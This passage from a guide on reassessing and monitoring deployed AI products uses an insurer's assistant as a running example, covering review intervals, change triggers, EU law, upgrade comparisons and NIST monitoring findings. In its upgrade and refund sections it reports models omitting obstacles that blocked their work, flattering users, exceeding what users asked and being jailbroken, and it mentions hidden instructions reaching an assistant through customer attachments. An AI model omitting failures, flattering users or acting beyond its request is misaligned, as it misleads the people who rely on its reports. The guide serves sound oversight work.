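| 90 days | €12,200 | 450 | €9,000 | €21,200 |
| 30 days | €36,500 | 150 | €3,000 | €39,500 |

The total is lowest where the two costs are equal:

best interval = √(2 × 365 × cost of a review / (faults per year × loss per day))

With the insurer's figures, the best interval is √(2 × 365 × 3,000 / 200), or about 105 days. The result is not very sensitive to errors in the estimates, because of the square root. If such a fault appeared only once in four years, the best interval would double to about 209 days. If each review were a complete 30-day assessment costing €18,000, the best interval would be about 256 days, which is a good reason to have a shorter kind of review.

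**When a review misses the fault.** The table's figures apply only if every review finds the fault. If each review has a 50% chance of finding it, the fault runs for an average of one and a half intervals instead of half of one. It then causes about 1,350 errors with 90-day reviews and 5,475 with yearly reviews. Even with that 50% chance, reviewing every 90 days would lead to fewer errors than a yearly review that always finds the fault.

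A random sample could easily miss this fault, since ten extra errors a day would add only 1.5 expected failures to 3,000 questions. But if all ten occur in the roughly 40 daily conversations about empty houses, 100 questions on that topic would produce about 25 failures. The scheduled review should therefore repeat the separate tests for dangerous topics, even if there is no time for the full set.

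Model providers release new models too often for scheduled reviews to keep up. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that pace, about seven models would appear between two 90-day reviews. Reviewing the assistant after each release would cost about €90,000 a year, more than twice the total for yearly review. Most of that money would be wasted, because a release matters to the insurer only if its product moves to the new model or the provider retires the old one. Triggering a review when either happens works better than shortening the interval between scheduled reviews.

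The calculation also doesn't suit harm that the company cannot compensate for. A fault in the insurer's ranking tool would affect about 1,500 applicants on average before a yearly review, 370 before a 90-day review and 120 before a monthly one. The insurer has to decide how many applicants it is prepared to treat unfairly before it reviews the tool, and it can't calculate that number from the cost of reviews.

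### Arguments for and against a calendar

The best argument for reassessing on a schedule is that some problems grow without any single event that would prompt a reassessment. Suppose the product team makes twelve small edits to the assistant's prompt in a year, and each raises the failure rate by 5% of its previous value. No edit looks important when the team compares it with the version before. Together they raise the rate by 80% (1.05^12 ≈ 1.80), from 20 failures a day to 36. Comparing the current version with the original baseline will reveal this increase, which a team that waits for a large change may miss.

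Triggers also depend on people paying attention. If the drafting aid's owner leaves and nobody takes over, no one will report that another department has started using it to answer complaints. The 2011 bank guidance says that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good times, which is another reason to keep checking when all seems well. The FDIC text adds that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. For an insurer, such a result would be a wrong answer that discourages a valid claim.

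The main argument against a fixed schedule is that people stop examining the product. After three reviews in which nothing had changed, a busy manager may copy the last report and change the date. The up-to-date file makes the product look safer than one with an overdue review, although nobody has examined either. A fixed interval also requires the same effort for a stable internal tool as for a product that changes every week. The small banks that ran full validations every year had this problem, and skilled staff who validate a simple model unnecessarily are not available for a riskier one.

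These objections are stronger against a long review that is the same for every product than against a short one timed by risk. They also concern how people carry out reviews, which a company can change. It can rotate the reviewers, require some new test questions each time, and occasionally plant a known error, such as an outdated policy document in a test copy of the assistant. If the reviewer doesn't find the error, the company learns that its review can miss problems of that kind.

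Without a review schedule, nothing would prompt anyone to look at a forgotten product. That is reason enough to keep one, as long as nobody uses a review date as an excuse to wait. If the insurer discovers a fault in February, it shouldn't wait until the April review to deal with it.

### Proposed intervals for each tier

None of the rules above gives an interval for products like the insurer's. The intervals below are judgements based on the arithmetic and the size of each tier. A company should adjust them once it knows how often its own reviews find something.

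| | Light | Standard | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short review | Every year, half a day | Every 90 days, 5 days | Every 30 days, 2 days |
| Complete reassessment | Only if the product moves to a higher tier | Every three years | Every year |
| Reviewer | A colleague from another team | Someone outside the product team, with a subject expert | The independent reviewer |
| If nobody does the review | Access ends automatically | The executive who approved the product must decide within two weeks | The company stops using the product |

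The monthly reviews in the full tier are short because they cover few cases. The ranking tool handles about 250 applicants a month, too few for reliable comparisons between small groups. The reviewer should combine several months of results for those comparisons and use the monthly reviews to check for complaints, overruled rankings and obvious errors.

Ending access automatically works for the drafting aid because employees can write their own letters for a few days. Cutting off the customer assistant that way would be reckless because the call centre couldn't take over its work without notice. An executive should have to choose between finishing the review, restricting the assistant and switching it off in an orderly way.

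For the insurer's 40 products, this schedule takes about 463 days of work a year.

| Tier | Products | Days a year for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Standard | 8 | 20 for short reviews, 10 for reassessment | 240 |
| Full | 2 | 24 for short reviews, 80 for reassessment | 208 |

That is about the same as the 460 days the insurer spent assessing all its products the first time. The real figure should be lower because a team repeating an assessment already has its test questions, definitions and risk register. Even so, a company that budgets only for assessments before launch will soon have to skip reviews or take staff from other work.

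The intervals can change with experience. If four reviews in a row find nothing important and the model version is fixed, a standard product could move to a review every 180 days. After an unpleasant surprise, the insurer should halve the interval until two reviews have gone well. A product whose provider can change the model under the same name should stay at 90 days or less. If California's rules apply to a product, the insurer also needs to run a smaller check at least once a month, such as an automatic rerun of its main tests.

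### What to examine when nothing seems to have changed

A reassessment after a change naturally concentrates on that change. If the insurer replaces its search software, the team tests the search. A scheduled review should start from the whole product and look for what nobody reported:

- **Differences from the baseline.** Compare the model name, prompt, documents, tools and permissions with the original record, and test the combined effect of small edits.
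- **Actual use.** Read a random sample of recent conversations and check whether the test questions still resemble them.
- **Assumptions.** Replace old estimates in the risk register with data, and decide whether each "unknown" is still acceptable.
- **Owners and safeguards.** Confirm that each risk's owner still works there and can stop the product, then try the fallback.
- **Outside conditions.** Check for changes in the law, the provider's usage policy and the contract, and for new kinds of attack.
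- **The triggers.** Pick ten entries from the change log and ask whether any of them should have led to a reassessment.
- **The need for the product.** Switch it off if hardly anyone uses it.

For the customer assistant, five days is enough for a modest version of this. Reading 200 real conversations and the answers to 300 test questions takes 25 hours, leaving about 12 hours for everything else.

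Some evidence becomes available only once a product is in use. The 2011 guidance called for "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with what later happened, and SR 26-2 keeps the idea. The insurer could take 200 recent claims from customers who had first asked the assistant about their loss, and compare the assistant's answer with the decision on each claim. This would show how often customers relied on a false promise of cover, which was the least certain estimate in the risk register.

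It would miss customers who were told that their loss was not covered and never claimed. To find them, the reviewer has to start from the conversations instead, pick those in which the assistant said a loss was excluded, and have a claims handler check the policy. If the assistant was wrong, the insurer can still invite the customer to claim, unless the deadline for claiming has passed. That deadline also limits how long the insurer can wait between reviews.

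The review should end in a signed decision to continue, change, restrict or stop the product, with the date of the next review. The reviewer should also record what they examined and what they found, even if they found nothing. "Read 200 conversations, found one wrong answer about the excess, corrected the document" is more useful to the next reviewer than "No material changes".

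## Which changes call for a reassessment

In one quarter, the insurer's team may edit the assistant's prompt three times and load new policy documents, the head of customer service may leave, and the model provider may move its servers. The team can't reopen the whole assessment after every change, but some are too important to wait for the next scheduled review.

For most changes, the response depends on what the change could affect. If it could alter what can go wrong, who could be hurt or how badly, the company should reopen the assessment, which means going back to the triage and the risk register and signing a new decision. If it could alter only how often a known failure happens, rerunning the tests is enough, as long as the results stay within the limits. If it could do neither, the company only needs to record it in the change log.

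### Sorting changes by layer

Schnurr sorts changes to AI systems into four layers: the model, the system around it, the safeguards and the organisation. Changes in users, purpose and law also matter, and they can happen without anyone modifying the product. The examples below are for the insurer's assistant.

| Layer | Record it | Rerun the tests | Reopen the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider releases a model that the assistant doesn't use | A new version of the same model, or a different reasoning setting | A model from another provider |
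| System | New colours in the chat window | An edited prompt, new search software or new policy documents | A tool that can act, or attachments from customers |
| Safeguards | A clearer label on the button for reaching staff | A new version of a filter, or a different threshold | Removal of a safeguard that the risk register relies on |
| Organisation | A new owner with the same authority | Shorter call-centre hours, which affect the handover to staff | Nobody left who can stop the product |
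| Users | More customers of the same kind | Customers who write in another language | Residents of sheltered housing, many of them vulnerable |
| Purpose | New advertising with the same promises | Questions about a second home insurance policy | Claims handlers using the assistant to decide claims |
| Law and contracts | Guidance that confirms current practice | A contract that sets a stricter limit on errors | A new law that covers the product, or a usage policy that forbids it |

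The size of an edit doesn't reliably show which column it belongs in. Adding "Keep answers under 80 words", for example, could make the assistant drop its message that the customer can still submit a claim. The insurer chose a standard assessment instead of a full one partly because of that message. Whoever sorts the changes should therefore check the risk register for safeguards that each change could affect.

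### The EU test for a substantial modification

EU law has its own test for which changes to a high-risk system call for a reassessment. From December 2027, it will apply to the insurer's tool for ranking job applicants, but not to the customer assistant.

Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change to a system already on the market or in service is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions:

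- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The system then needs a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4), from whichever company made the change.

Schnurr traces the idea to EU product safety rules. The European Commission's 2022 "Blue Guide" treats a modified product as new if three conditions are met: its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee; the hazard is different or the risk is higher; and someone supplies the product or puts it into service. A workshop that fits a saw with a much stronger motor could meet these conditions, but replacing a worn motor with an identical one is maintenance. Software updates can also count as maintenance if they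 don't affect compliance. Even after a substantial modification, the company does not have to repeat tests of anything the change does not affect.

The test is harder to apply to a model than to a saw. An engineer can compare a stronger motor's power rating with the old motor's, but a retrained model may become more accurate for most people and less accurate for some. The EU AI Act does not specify how large a shift in accuracy "affects" compliance. Article 96, as amended, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no date, and the Commission had not issued them when Schnurr wrote in June 2026.

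Schnurr suggests that the guidelines include lists of changes that do and don't count, as EU guidance on medical software does. Another possible model is the draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, which has a nearly identical definition. The draft has companies ask whether an update opens new ways to attack the product, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. These questions are close to the two above, so a company that sorts its changes this way now probably won't have to start again when the guidelines are published.

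### One hiring tool and five changes

Schnurr applies the test to the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department later uses it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. The tool now has a second high-risk purpose, new data and a new function, none of which the vendor assessed. These changes are very likely a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

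The other four versions of the story each contain only one change. Schnurr does not settle whether these changes call for a reassessment, so the last column gives a judgement about what a careful company would do in the meantime.

| Change | Why the legal answer is unclear | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | The purpose grows but stays within the same listed use | Reopen: the vendor assessed the tool for shop jobs, not for accountants |
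| The retailer retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications | The data are of the same kind, but accuracy may shift between groups | Rerun the tests, including comparisons between groups |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using the vendor's own settings page | No code or training data change, but different people get through | Rerun the tests on past applications |
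| The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one | It depends on whether the vendor's conformity assessment anticipated the swap | Rerun everything, and reopen if any group does worse |

The model swap is the version that most builders will face. Suppose the old model judges 80% of applicants correctly, whatever language they grew up with. The new one is right for 86% of native speakers and 70% of people who write in a second language. If one applicant in ten belongs to the second group, overall accuracy is

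0.9 × 86% + 0.1 × 70% = 84.4%

The vendor could truthfully advertise an improvement of more than four points, even though the error rate for second-language applicants has risen from 20% to 30%. A retailer that reran only an overall accuracy test would approve the new model.

The retailer might also never hear that the model was swapped. Schnurr finds that the Act contains little on how companies along the chain should tell each other about modifications. The retailer's contract should therefore require notice of a new model, with its accuracy figures for each group.

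### Changes planned in advance

A change that the provider planned and assessed from the start is not a substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), this includes changes to systems that keep learning after launch, if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The vendor of the hiring tool could, for example, plan to retrain it every year and commit to minimum accuracy for each group. As long as the retrained tool met those minimums, the vendor could keep retraining it without a new conformity assessment.

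The US medical-device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has a more developed version of this idea. A manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" when it applies to sell a device. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, gives the plan three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
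- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the protocol keeps the risks under control

Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new application if it follows the protocol. The FDA expects these changes to be specific enough to test. A commitment to move to the latest language model when it comes out would be unlikely to qualify, because nobody can assess the effects of a model that doesn't exist yet.

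The main difference from EU law is that the FDA examines the plan before the device goes on sale. For most uses in Annex III of the AI Act, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outsider has to approve its list of planned changes. Schnurr calls the breadth of that first assessment a strategic choice, because it determines who has to reassess what later. A vendor could be tempted to list every change it can think of and test few of them, so its customers should ask to see the test limits as well as the list.

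The insurer can use the three-part plan for its assistant, although no law requires it. The plan could let the product manager approve a newer version of the same model if the tools stay the same, the new version still meets every pass mark from the launch, and it goes to 1% of customers first. It would also name the most likely side effects, such as shorter answers that leave out the message about claiming. An executive would have to approve only changes outside the plan.

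### When one update upsets other systems

A plan of this kind covers one product. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four high-risk systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment. System A estimates the risk of an operation for each patient. System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, with more cautious doses if A's score is high. System C monitors patients on the ward and sounds an alarm sooner for those A rated high-risk. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and discharge patients.

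A's vendor then recalibrates its model on more recent patients, as its change control plan allows, and A becomes more accurate for elderly people. Suppose C uses its more sensitive alarms for anyone with a score of at least 10%. An 80-year-old patient's score drops from 12% to 9%, so C switches to the less sensitive setting, although the patient is as ill as before. The 10% cut-off made sense only for the old scores. If the less sensitive setting makes C report a problem later, D may suggest sending the patient home too early.

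The vendor of A has improved its product, and B, C and D are unchanged. The update is probably not a substantial modification, and Schnurr finds it unclear how the law should identify where the risk has changed or divide responsibility for that change.

The hospital is in the best position to catch the problem, because each vendor sees only its own system. It should keep a list of which systems use each output and, when one system changes, reassess all those that depend on it. Before accepting A's update, it could run the records of past patients through the whole chain with the old and the new version, and look at everyone whose alarm setting changes. The insurer needs the same kind of list if, for example, another tool uses the assistant's conversation summaries to decide which claims are urgent.

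### Upgrades that improve one behaviour and worsen another

Model providers announce new versions as improvements, and overall they usually are. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer tokens. In OpenAI's tests, the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier, and scored about the same on most alignment tests. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding product substantially reduced these omissions, but products without those instructions do not get that benefit.

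For the insurer, that one weakness could outweigh the improvements. If the search software fails to return the customer's policy, the assistant should say so. A model that is more likely to omit this warning may instead answer from general knowledge of home insurance and promise cover the customer doesn't have. The insurer can test for this by withholding the policy in 50 conversations and counting how often the assistant reports that it couldn't find it.

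According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's system card also reported that the new models were worse at resisting jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. That adjustment could affect a builder's product too, for instance if the assistant began to refuse harmless questions about burglary.

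Early users' opinions can't replace a builder's own tests. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that early testers complained of unproductive loops and tasks that ended too soon, despite the models' impressive benchmark results. OpenAI believes some of these testers missed last-minute improvements to the models. If so, they tested slightly different versions from the ones customers received, which is a good reason to record the exact version and date of every test.

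Earlier releases also brought a mixture of improvements and setbacks. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that the "thinking" version of GPT-5.2 resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor, while the "instant" version did worse, partly because of errors by the grader. A builder using the instant version would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the thinking version's score. In July 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user wanted in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. Two months later, OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A builder that took every upgrade would have seen its product get worse in this respect and then better, even if it changed nothing else.

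In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests before the release measured flattery. Tests can only catch regressions in what they measure, so a few people should also read ordinary conversations with a new version before customers get it.

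### Comparing two versions on the same questions

The insurer can learn more about an upgrade by asking both versions the same questions than by comparing two separate scores. For example, it could ask each version 1,000 questions and count any factual mistake about a policy as a failure.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 969 | 18 |
| **Old version wrong** | 10 | 3 |

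The old version fails 13 times and the new one 21 times, an apparent increase of more than half. Only 28 questions help show which version is better, because on the other 972 both versions were right or both were wrong. On those 28, the new version fixed 10 failures and added 18.

If the versions were equally good, each of those 28 questions would be as likely to be a fix as a new failure, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10, in either direction, is

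p = 2 × Σ C(28, k) / 2^28, for k from 0 to 10, ≈ 0.18

Two equally good versions would differ by this much nearly one time in five, so the result does not prove that the upgrade does harm.

A finding of "no significant difference" does not prove that the upgrade is safe, although teams often read it that way. The failure rate rose by 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about √28 / 1,000, or 0.53 points. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 1.8. At 20,000 conversations a day, that range is equivalent to between 47 fewer and 367 more mistakes a day.

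The insurer should decide beforehand how large an increase it would tolerate. If the limit is 0.5 points, or 100 extra mistakes a day, the upgrade passes only if the whole interval lies below that, which it doesn't here. Even if the upgrade had fixed as many answers as it broke, the insurer would have needed about 4,300 questions to rule out an increase of 0.5 points. It should also set the number of questions in advance, because a team that keeps adding questions until the result looks good is more likely to pass a bad upgrade.

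Someone should read all 28 pairs of differing answers, which takes about three hours. If the 18 new failures concern 18 different topics, they may be due to chance. If 12 of them involve the same exclusion, the team has found a fault it can correct, whatever the p-value. The team should also run the old version twice on the same questions. If 20 answers switch between right and wrong from one run to the next, most of the 28 differences are probably ordinary variation.

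The team has spent months adjusting its prompt to the old model, so the new one may do badly only because the prompt doesn't suit it. To make the comparison fair, the team can adjust the prompt for the new model, but it then has to compare both versions on new questions. It still needs the separate tests on empty houses and other dangerous topics.

### Version pinning and forced retirement

If a result is unclear, the insurer's response depends on whether it can keep the old version. Many providers offer two kinds of model name. An alias always points to the latest version, so the product changes whenever the provider updates the model. A fixed name, which often includes a date, refers to a single version, and using it is called version pinning.

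Pinning a model version lets the builder choose when to switch to a new one. The builder can test the new version while customers stay on the old one, and go back if something goes wrong. But the provider can still change its servers or filters, which can also affect answers, so the builder still needs to rerun the product's tests occasionally. If the builder forgets about the pinned version, the product may miss improvements.

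Pinning is also temporary, because providers eventually stop running old models. The OpenAI developer documentation that includes the *GPT-6.2* page has a changelog and a separate deprecations page, which lists models and functions due to be removed. A pinned version can become old quickly. For example, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and, as Keverenge recounts, followed it with GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and the two GPT-6.2 models by 18 November.

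Suppose the insurer's provider gives 60 days' notice before it retires a model version. Testing the replacement takes ten days, and the releases to 1% and then 10% of customers take 15 days each. That leaves 20 days to fix any problems. With only 30 days' notice, the insurer would have to skip the 10% release. The insurer should therefore try out the likely replacement as soon as the provider releases it, even if it doesn't plan to switch yet.

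Given the unclear result above, an insurer that still has months on the old version should stay there, read the 28 pairs and run a larger test. An insurer whose version is retired next week has to switch, but it could launch the new version with more human review, hand the topics with new failures to staff, or try a third model. It can't go back after the retirement date, so it should decide beforehand what to do if the new version performs worse than expected.

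A builder can avoid forced model retirement by running an open-weight model on its own servers. The builder then has to maintain those servers and find faults that a provider might otherwise have corrected.

### What existing logs can establish before a change

Testing a change on customers exposes them to the risk the test is meant to measure, and testing it in advance takes time. Companies can sometimes use their existing logs of how the current version behaved instead. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out when those logs are enough and when a company needs new runs.

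They studied AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer, and changes to the rule that decides whether an agent's next action may go ahead. Their method replays each logged task under the new rule until the first step at which the new rule would have acted differently. There are three possible outcomes:

- **The rules never differ.** The recorded result also holds for the new rule.
- **The new rule would have stopped the task.** The log shows any harm up to that point, and the company decides how to count an unfinished task.
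- **The new rule would have refused the action and let the agent try something else.** The log can't show what the agent would have done next, because no refusal ever happened.

Zhao and colleagues logged 7,200 tasks and considered two stricter rules that refuse an action and allow another attempt. They would approve a rule only if they could be 95% confident that the agent would break the safety policy in at most 25% of tasks, and if it also completed enough of them. (The harm rates are high because the tests took place in an isolated environment with tasks that gave the agent chances to break the policy.)

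| Share of tasks with harm | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible range from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Estimate after targeted reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Result of live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

The lower end of each range assumes that no agent does harm after a refusal, and the upper end assumes that every agent does. Both ranges include 25%, so the log alone could not justify either decision, and logging more tasks of the same kind would not have helped. A company that treated every refusal as the end of the task would have used the lower figure and wrongly approved Rule 1.

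Because Zhao and colleagues had saved the state of the computer before every risky-looking step, they could rerun only the tasks that the new rules would have interrupted, starting from the point of the refusal. Rule 1 affected 14% of the tasks and Rule 2 affected 41%. The reruns led to the same two decisions as the live tests and needed half as many calls to the agent as a live test just large enough to reach those decisions. That comparison assumes the company already has the log, and the researchers worked out the size of the live test afterwards. They also used models from only one open-weight family, so the saving could be quite different with other models.

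**New models.** When Zhao and colleagues replayed 99 logged tasks, the original model reproduced all of them exactly and a new model reproduced none, so the logs were no help in predicting the new model's effect. Old logs therefore can't replace the paired comparison above. The same problem arises when the model behind a fixed name changes without notice, because the logs then describe a model that is no longer running. This is another reason to pin versions and to record the version with every conversation.

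Recording the time of each harmful step also lowered the limit on harm that the researchers could certify for a rule that stops tasks, from 15.9% to 6.4%. Without the times, they couldn't tell whether the harm came before or after the stop. Suppose the insurer wants to hand every conversation to staff after the fifth message. That would prevent a false promise of cover in the seventh message but not one in the third. If the log records only that a conversation contained a false promise, the insurer can't tell how many the handover would prevent.

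**Testing parts together.** In another experiment, a second agent continued the work of a first. Zhao and colleagues found that the second agent did harm in 17.8% of runs when tested on its own from a clean start, compared with 11.5% when it took over from the first and about 11.8% when it started from a saved handover. Testing the agent on its own overstated the harm here but could understate it in a different system, so the hospital should test C with the scores that A actually produces.

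The insurer could use the same approach for a new filter that passes questions about water damage to staff if the customer hasn't said whether anyone lives in the house. If 180 of 3,000 logged conversations would set off the filter, the results for the other 2,820 still hold. Claims handlers would have to replay only those 180, which would take nine hours instead of 150.

The shortcut works only if the rest of the product stays the same. If the team puts the new rule in the system prompt instead, the model's instructions change in every conversation, and its answers about theft may change too. Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect when they added a new rule to an agent's prompt. The agent gave up on 181 of 400 tasks, more than predicted from the old logs. After a change to the prompt, the insurer should rerun the tests for all topics.

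### The insurer's triggers

The insurer can now list the changes that would trigger a reassessment of the customer assistant and, for each change, name someone able to notice it.

| Trigger | Response | Who has to notice | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider announces the retirement of the pinned version | Compare the replacement on the same questions, then release it in stages | Product manager, who follows the provider's notices | Start within a week |
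| The model or its servers seem to have changed without notice | Rerun the main tests and ask the provider | Product team, through automatic checks | Within two days |
| Someone edits the prompt | Rerun the tests and compare with the original baseline | Product team | Before release |
| New policy wording | Write questions on each changed clause, and check that the old document is gone | Head of claims | Before customers receive the new policy |
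| A looser filter or rule for handing over to staff | Rerun the attacks and the conversations with distressed customers; reopen if the register relies on the old rule | Head of security | Before release |
| Attachments from customers | Reopen, because three of five testers got hidden instructions through | Product manager | Before release |
| The owner of a risk leaves | Record it and name a successor; restrict the product if there is none | Head of customer service | Within two weeks |
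| Claims handlers start using the assistant to decide claims | Stop that use, or reopen | Head of claims | At once |
| The law or the provider's usage policy changes | Record it, or reopen if it affects the assistant | Legal team | Before it takes effect |
| The assistant gains the power to issue refunds | Reopen as a full assessment | The executive who approved the product | Before anyone builds it |

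A serious incident also reopens the assessment, even if nothing in the product has changed.

If the insurer makes 60 changes a year, it might record 45 of them, rerun tests for 12 and reopen the assessment for three. Recording a change takes ten minutes, rerunning tests takes two days and reopening the assessment takes ten, so the total is about 55 days of work a year. Reopening the assessment for all 60 would take 600 days. The team can reduce the number of reruns by collecting its prompt edits into one monthly release, as long as it can still undo each edit separately to find which one caused a new failure.

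Some changes will still escape reassessment because each is too small to matter on its own. For high-risk systems, Schnurr suggests that the authorities consider checking periodically whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial modification, although this would add to companies' compliance work. The insurer gets most of the benefit of such a check by comparing each monthly release with the original baseline as well as the previous version.

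### The day the assistant can issue refunds

A year after launch, the insurer wants the assistant to refund premiums to customers who cancel a policy or pay twice. The developers may only need to add one function to its list of tools. The change probably matters little under EU law, because refunding a home insurance premium is not on the list of high-risk uses. But under the insurer's own triage, a product that pays out money without anyone's approval belongs in the full tier, so the assessment grows from 30 days to 80 and the short reviews become monthly.

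Suppose 200 customers a day ask for a refund and the average refund is €80. If the assistant gets one in a hundred wrong, it makes two wrong payments a day, or about €58,000 a year. That is an ordinary business risk, which the insurer can estimate by testing. But the average failure rate with ordinary customers does not predict losses from fraud, because someone who finds a message that produces an undeserved refund can send it repeatedly from a script. A thousand such payments in one night would cost €80,000.

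The insurer can't test refunds by replaying logged conversations, because none of them contains a refund. The earlier tests of answers about cover are also out of date. The model now receives a description of the refund tool with every question, and may offer money to a customer who only wanted an explanation. The insurer has to rerun those tests and write new ones for wrong amounts, wrong accounts and attempts at fraud.

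Later model upgrades will also carry more risk. When the assistant could only write text, a model that went slightly beyond the customer's request produced an unnecessary paragraph, but with the refund tool it could cancel a policy or send a payment that nobody asked for. Rerunning the existing tests used to be enough for a new model version, but each one should now also pass a separate set of tests on staying within the customer's request.

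The insurer could also let the assistant prepare each refund and have an employee approve it. At three minutes each, approving 200 refunds a day takes ten hours of work. If employees actually check the amount and the account, the product can stay in the standard tier, though adding the new tool still requires reopening the assessment. After a few months, the insurer would have a log of several thousand proposed refunds, with the employees' corrections, that it could use to decide whether to let the assistant pay small amounts on its own.

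## Monitoring after launch and responding to incidents

Monitoring means measuring how a product behaves while it is in use. The insurer can collect some evidence, such as employees' corrections to proposed refunds, only at this stage. Monitoring also covers questions that nobody on the team thought of. If the team imagined only homeowners, for example, no test will have covered tenants' questions about their landlord's policy. Monitoring can also show what customers did with the assistant's answers.

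The team should use these results to update the risk assessment. It can add the tenants' questions to the test set and use data on refused claims to replace the guess that 1% of misinformed customers act on the answer. It can also reopen the assessment after an unexpected rise in failures, just as it can after a planned change.

### What NIST found about monitoring

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025 for the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4). The workshops included 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium and its field, which adds up to 216, although the report gives the total as over 250. They sorted statements from the papers and workshops into six categories of monitoring.

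| Category | What it checks | What the insurer could watch |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | False promises of cover in a sample of conversations |
| Operations | Whether the service is consistent | Response times, and searches that return no policy |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How many customers open the linked clause |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Bursts of nearly identical messages |
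| Compliance | Laws, standards and internal rules | Whether the notice about AI appears in every chat |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether customers who use the assistant abandon more valid claims |

The main finding is that validated methods, good practice and even shared terms are still at an early stage. Workshop participants said they lacked standards to monitor against and often didn't know which measures to choose. Human factors made up a larger share of the issues they raised than of those in the papers, which could mean that researchers have neglected the subject.

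This evidence comes from what practitioners and researchers said, so it shows common difficulties but not how often monitoring fails. The literature review also stopped in June 2025, and some tools have probably improved since. Still, a builder that buys monitoring software shouldn't assume it works. The insurer can check by adding 20 old conversations with known mistakes to the ones its staff read and counting how many the staff catch.

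### Six signals and what they miss

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random conversations read by staff | Any kind of failure, including unexpected ones | Rare failures, often for weeks |
| Automated grader | Known kinds of failure, across all the traffic | Failures that nobody told it to look for, and some that it gets wrong |
| Complaints | Harm that has already happened | Mistakes that customers don't notice |
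| Overrides, where staff correct an output | Mistakes that an expert recognises | Outputs that staff never see or no longer check |
| Refusals and handovers to staff | A filter that is too strict, or a search that has stopped working | Confident wrong answers |
| Cost per conversation | Loops, or a script that sends thousands of messages | Wrong answers of normal length |

Complaints come long after the first errors. Suppose the assistant makes 20 false promises a day and 1% of those customers act on them, so that one customer orders repairs every five days. If the insurer takes another six weeks to refuse the claim, the first complaint arrives after about 47 days, by which time some 940 customers have had the wrong answer.

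A pop-up survey is faster but gives a distorted picture. One workshop participant expected most people to ignore such surveys and the unhappy ones to answer. If 5% of customers were unhappy and 20% of them responded, compared with 2% of the others, about a third of the responses would be negative. The survey also measures satisfaction rather than accuracy, and a customer who has just received a false promise of cover is probably satisfied.

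A low override rate is ambiguous. If recruiters change only 2% of the ranking tool's lists, the lists may be good, or the recruiters may have stopped checking them. The insurer could find out which by giving recruiters old applications with a few deliberately bad rankings.

Workshop participants also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data is easiest to find. Cost and response times are easy to collect, so a dashboard can show plenty of both while nobody checks the assistant's answers. Another worry was Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve it. If the product manager's bonus depends on few handovers, the assistant may answer questions it should pass to staff.

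### How long a fault can stay hidden

Suppose a new fault produces a false promise in one conversation in 1,000, and staff read 200 random conversations a day. The chance that they see at least one on a given day is

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

As in the tests before launch, a 95% chance of seeing a failure this rare requires about 3,000 conversations. Reading them takes 15 days, during which about 300 customers get a false promise. If the readers miss one in four of the mistakes they read, reaching the same 95% chance takes 20 days, and about 400 customers get a false promise in that time.

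One failure also doesn't show that anything has changed, because the insurer knew when it launched the assistant that it makes some mistakes. Suppose the usual rate is one failure in 3,000 conversations, and the insurer raises the alarm when it finds four or more in 3,000. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is only 2%. But if the rate has tripled to one in 1,000, the chance of an alarm is only 35%. Several failures on the same topic are often a better warning than the total number.

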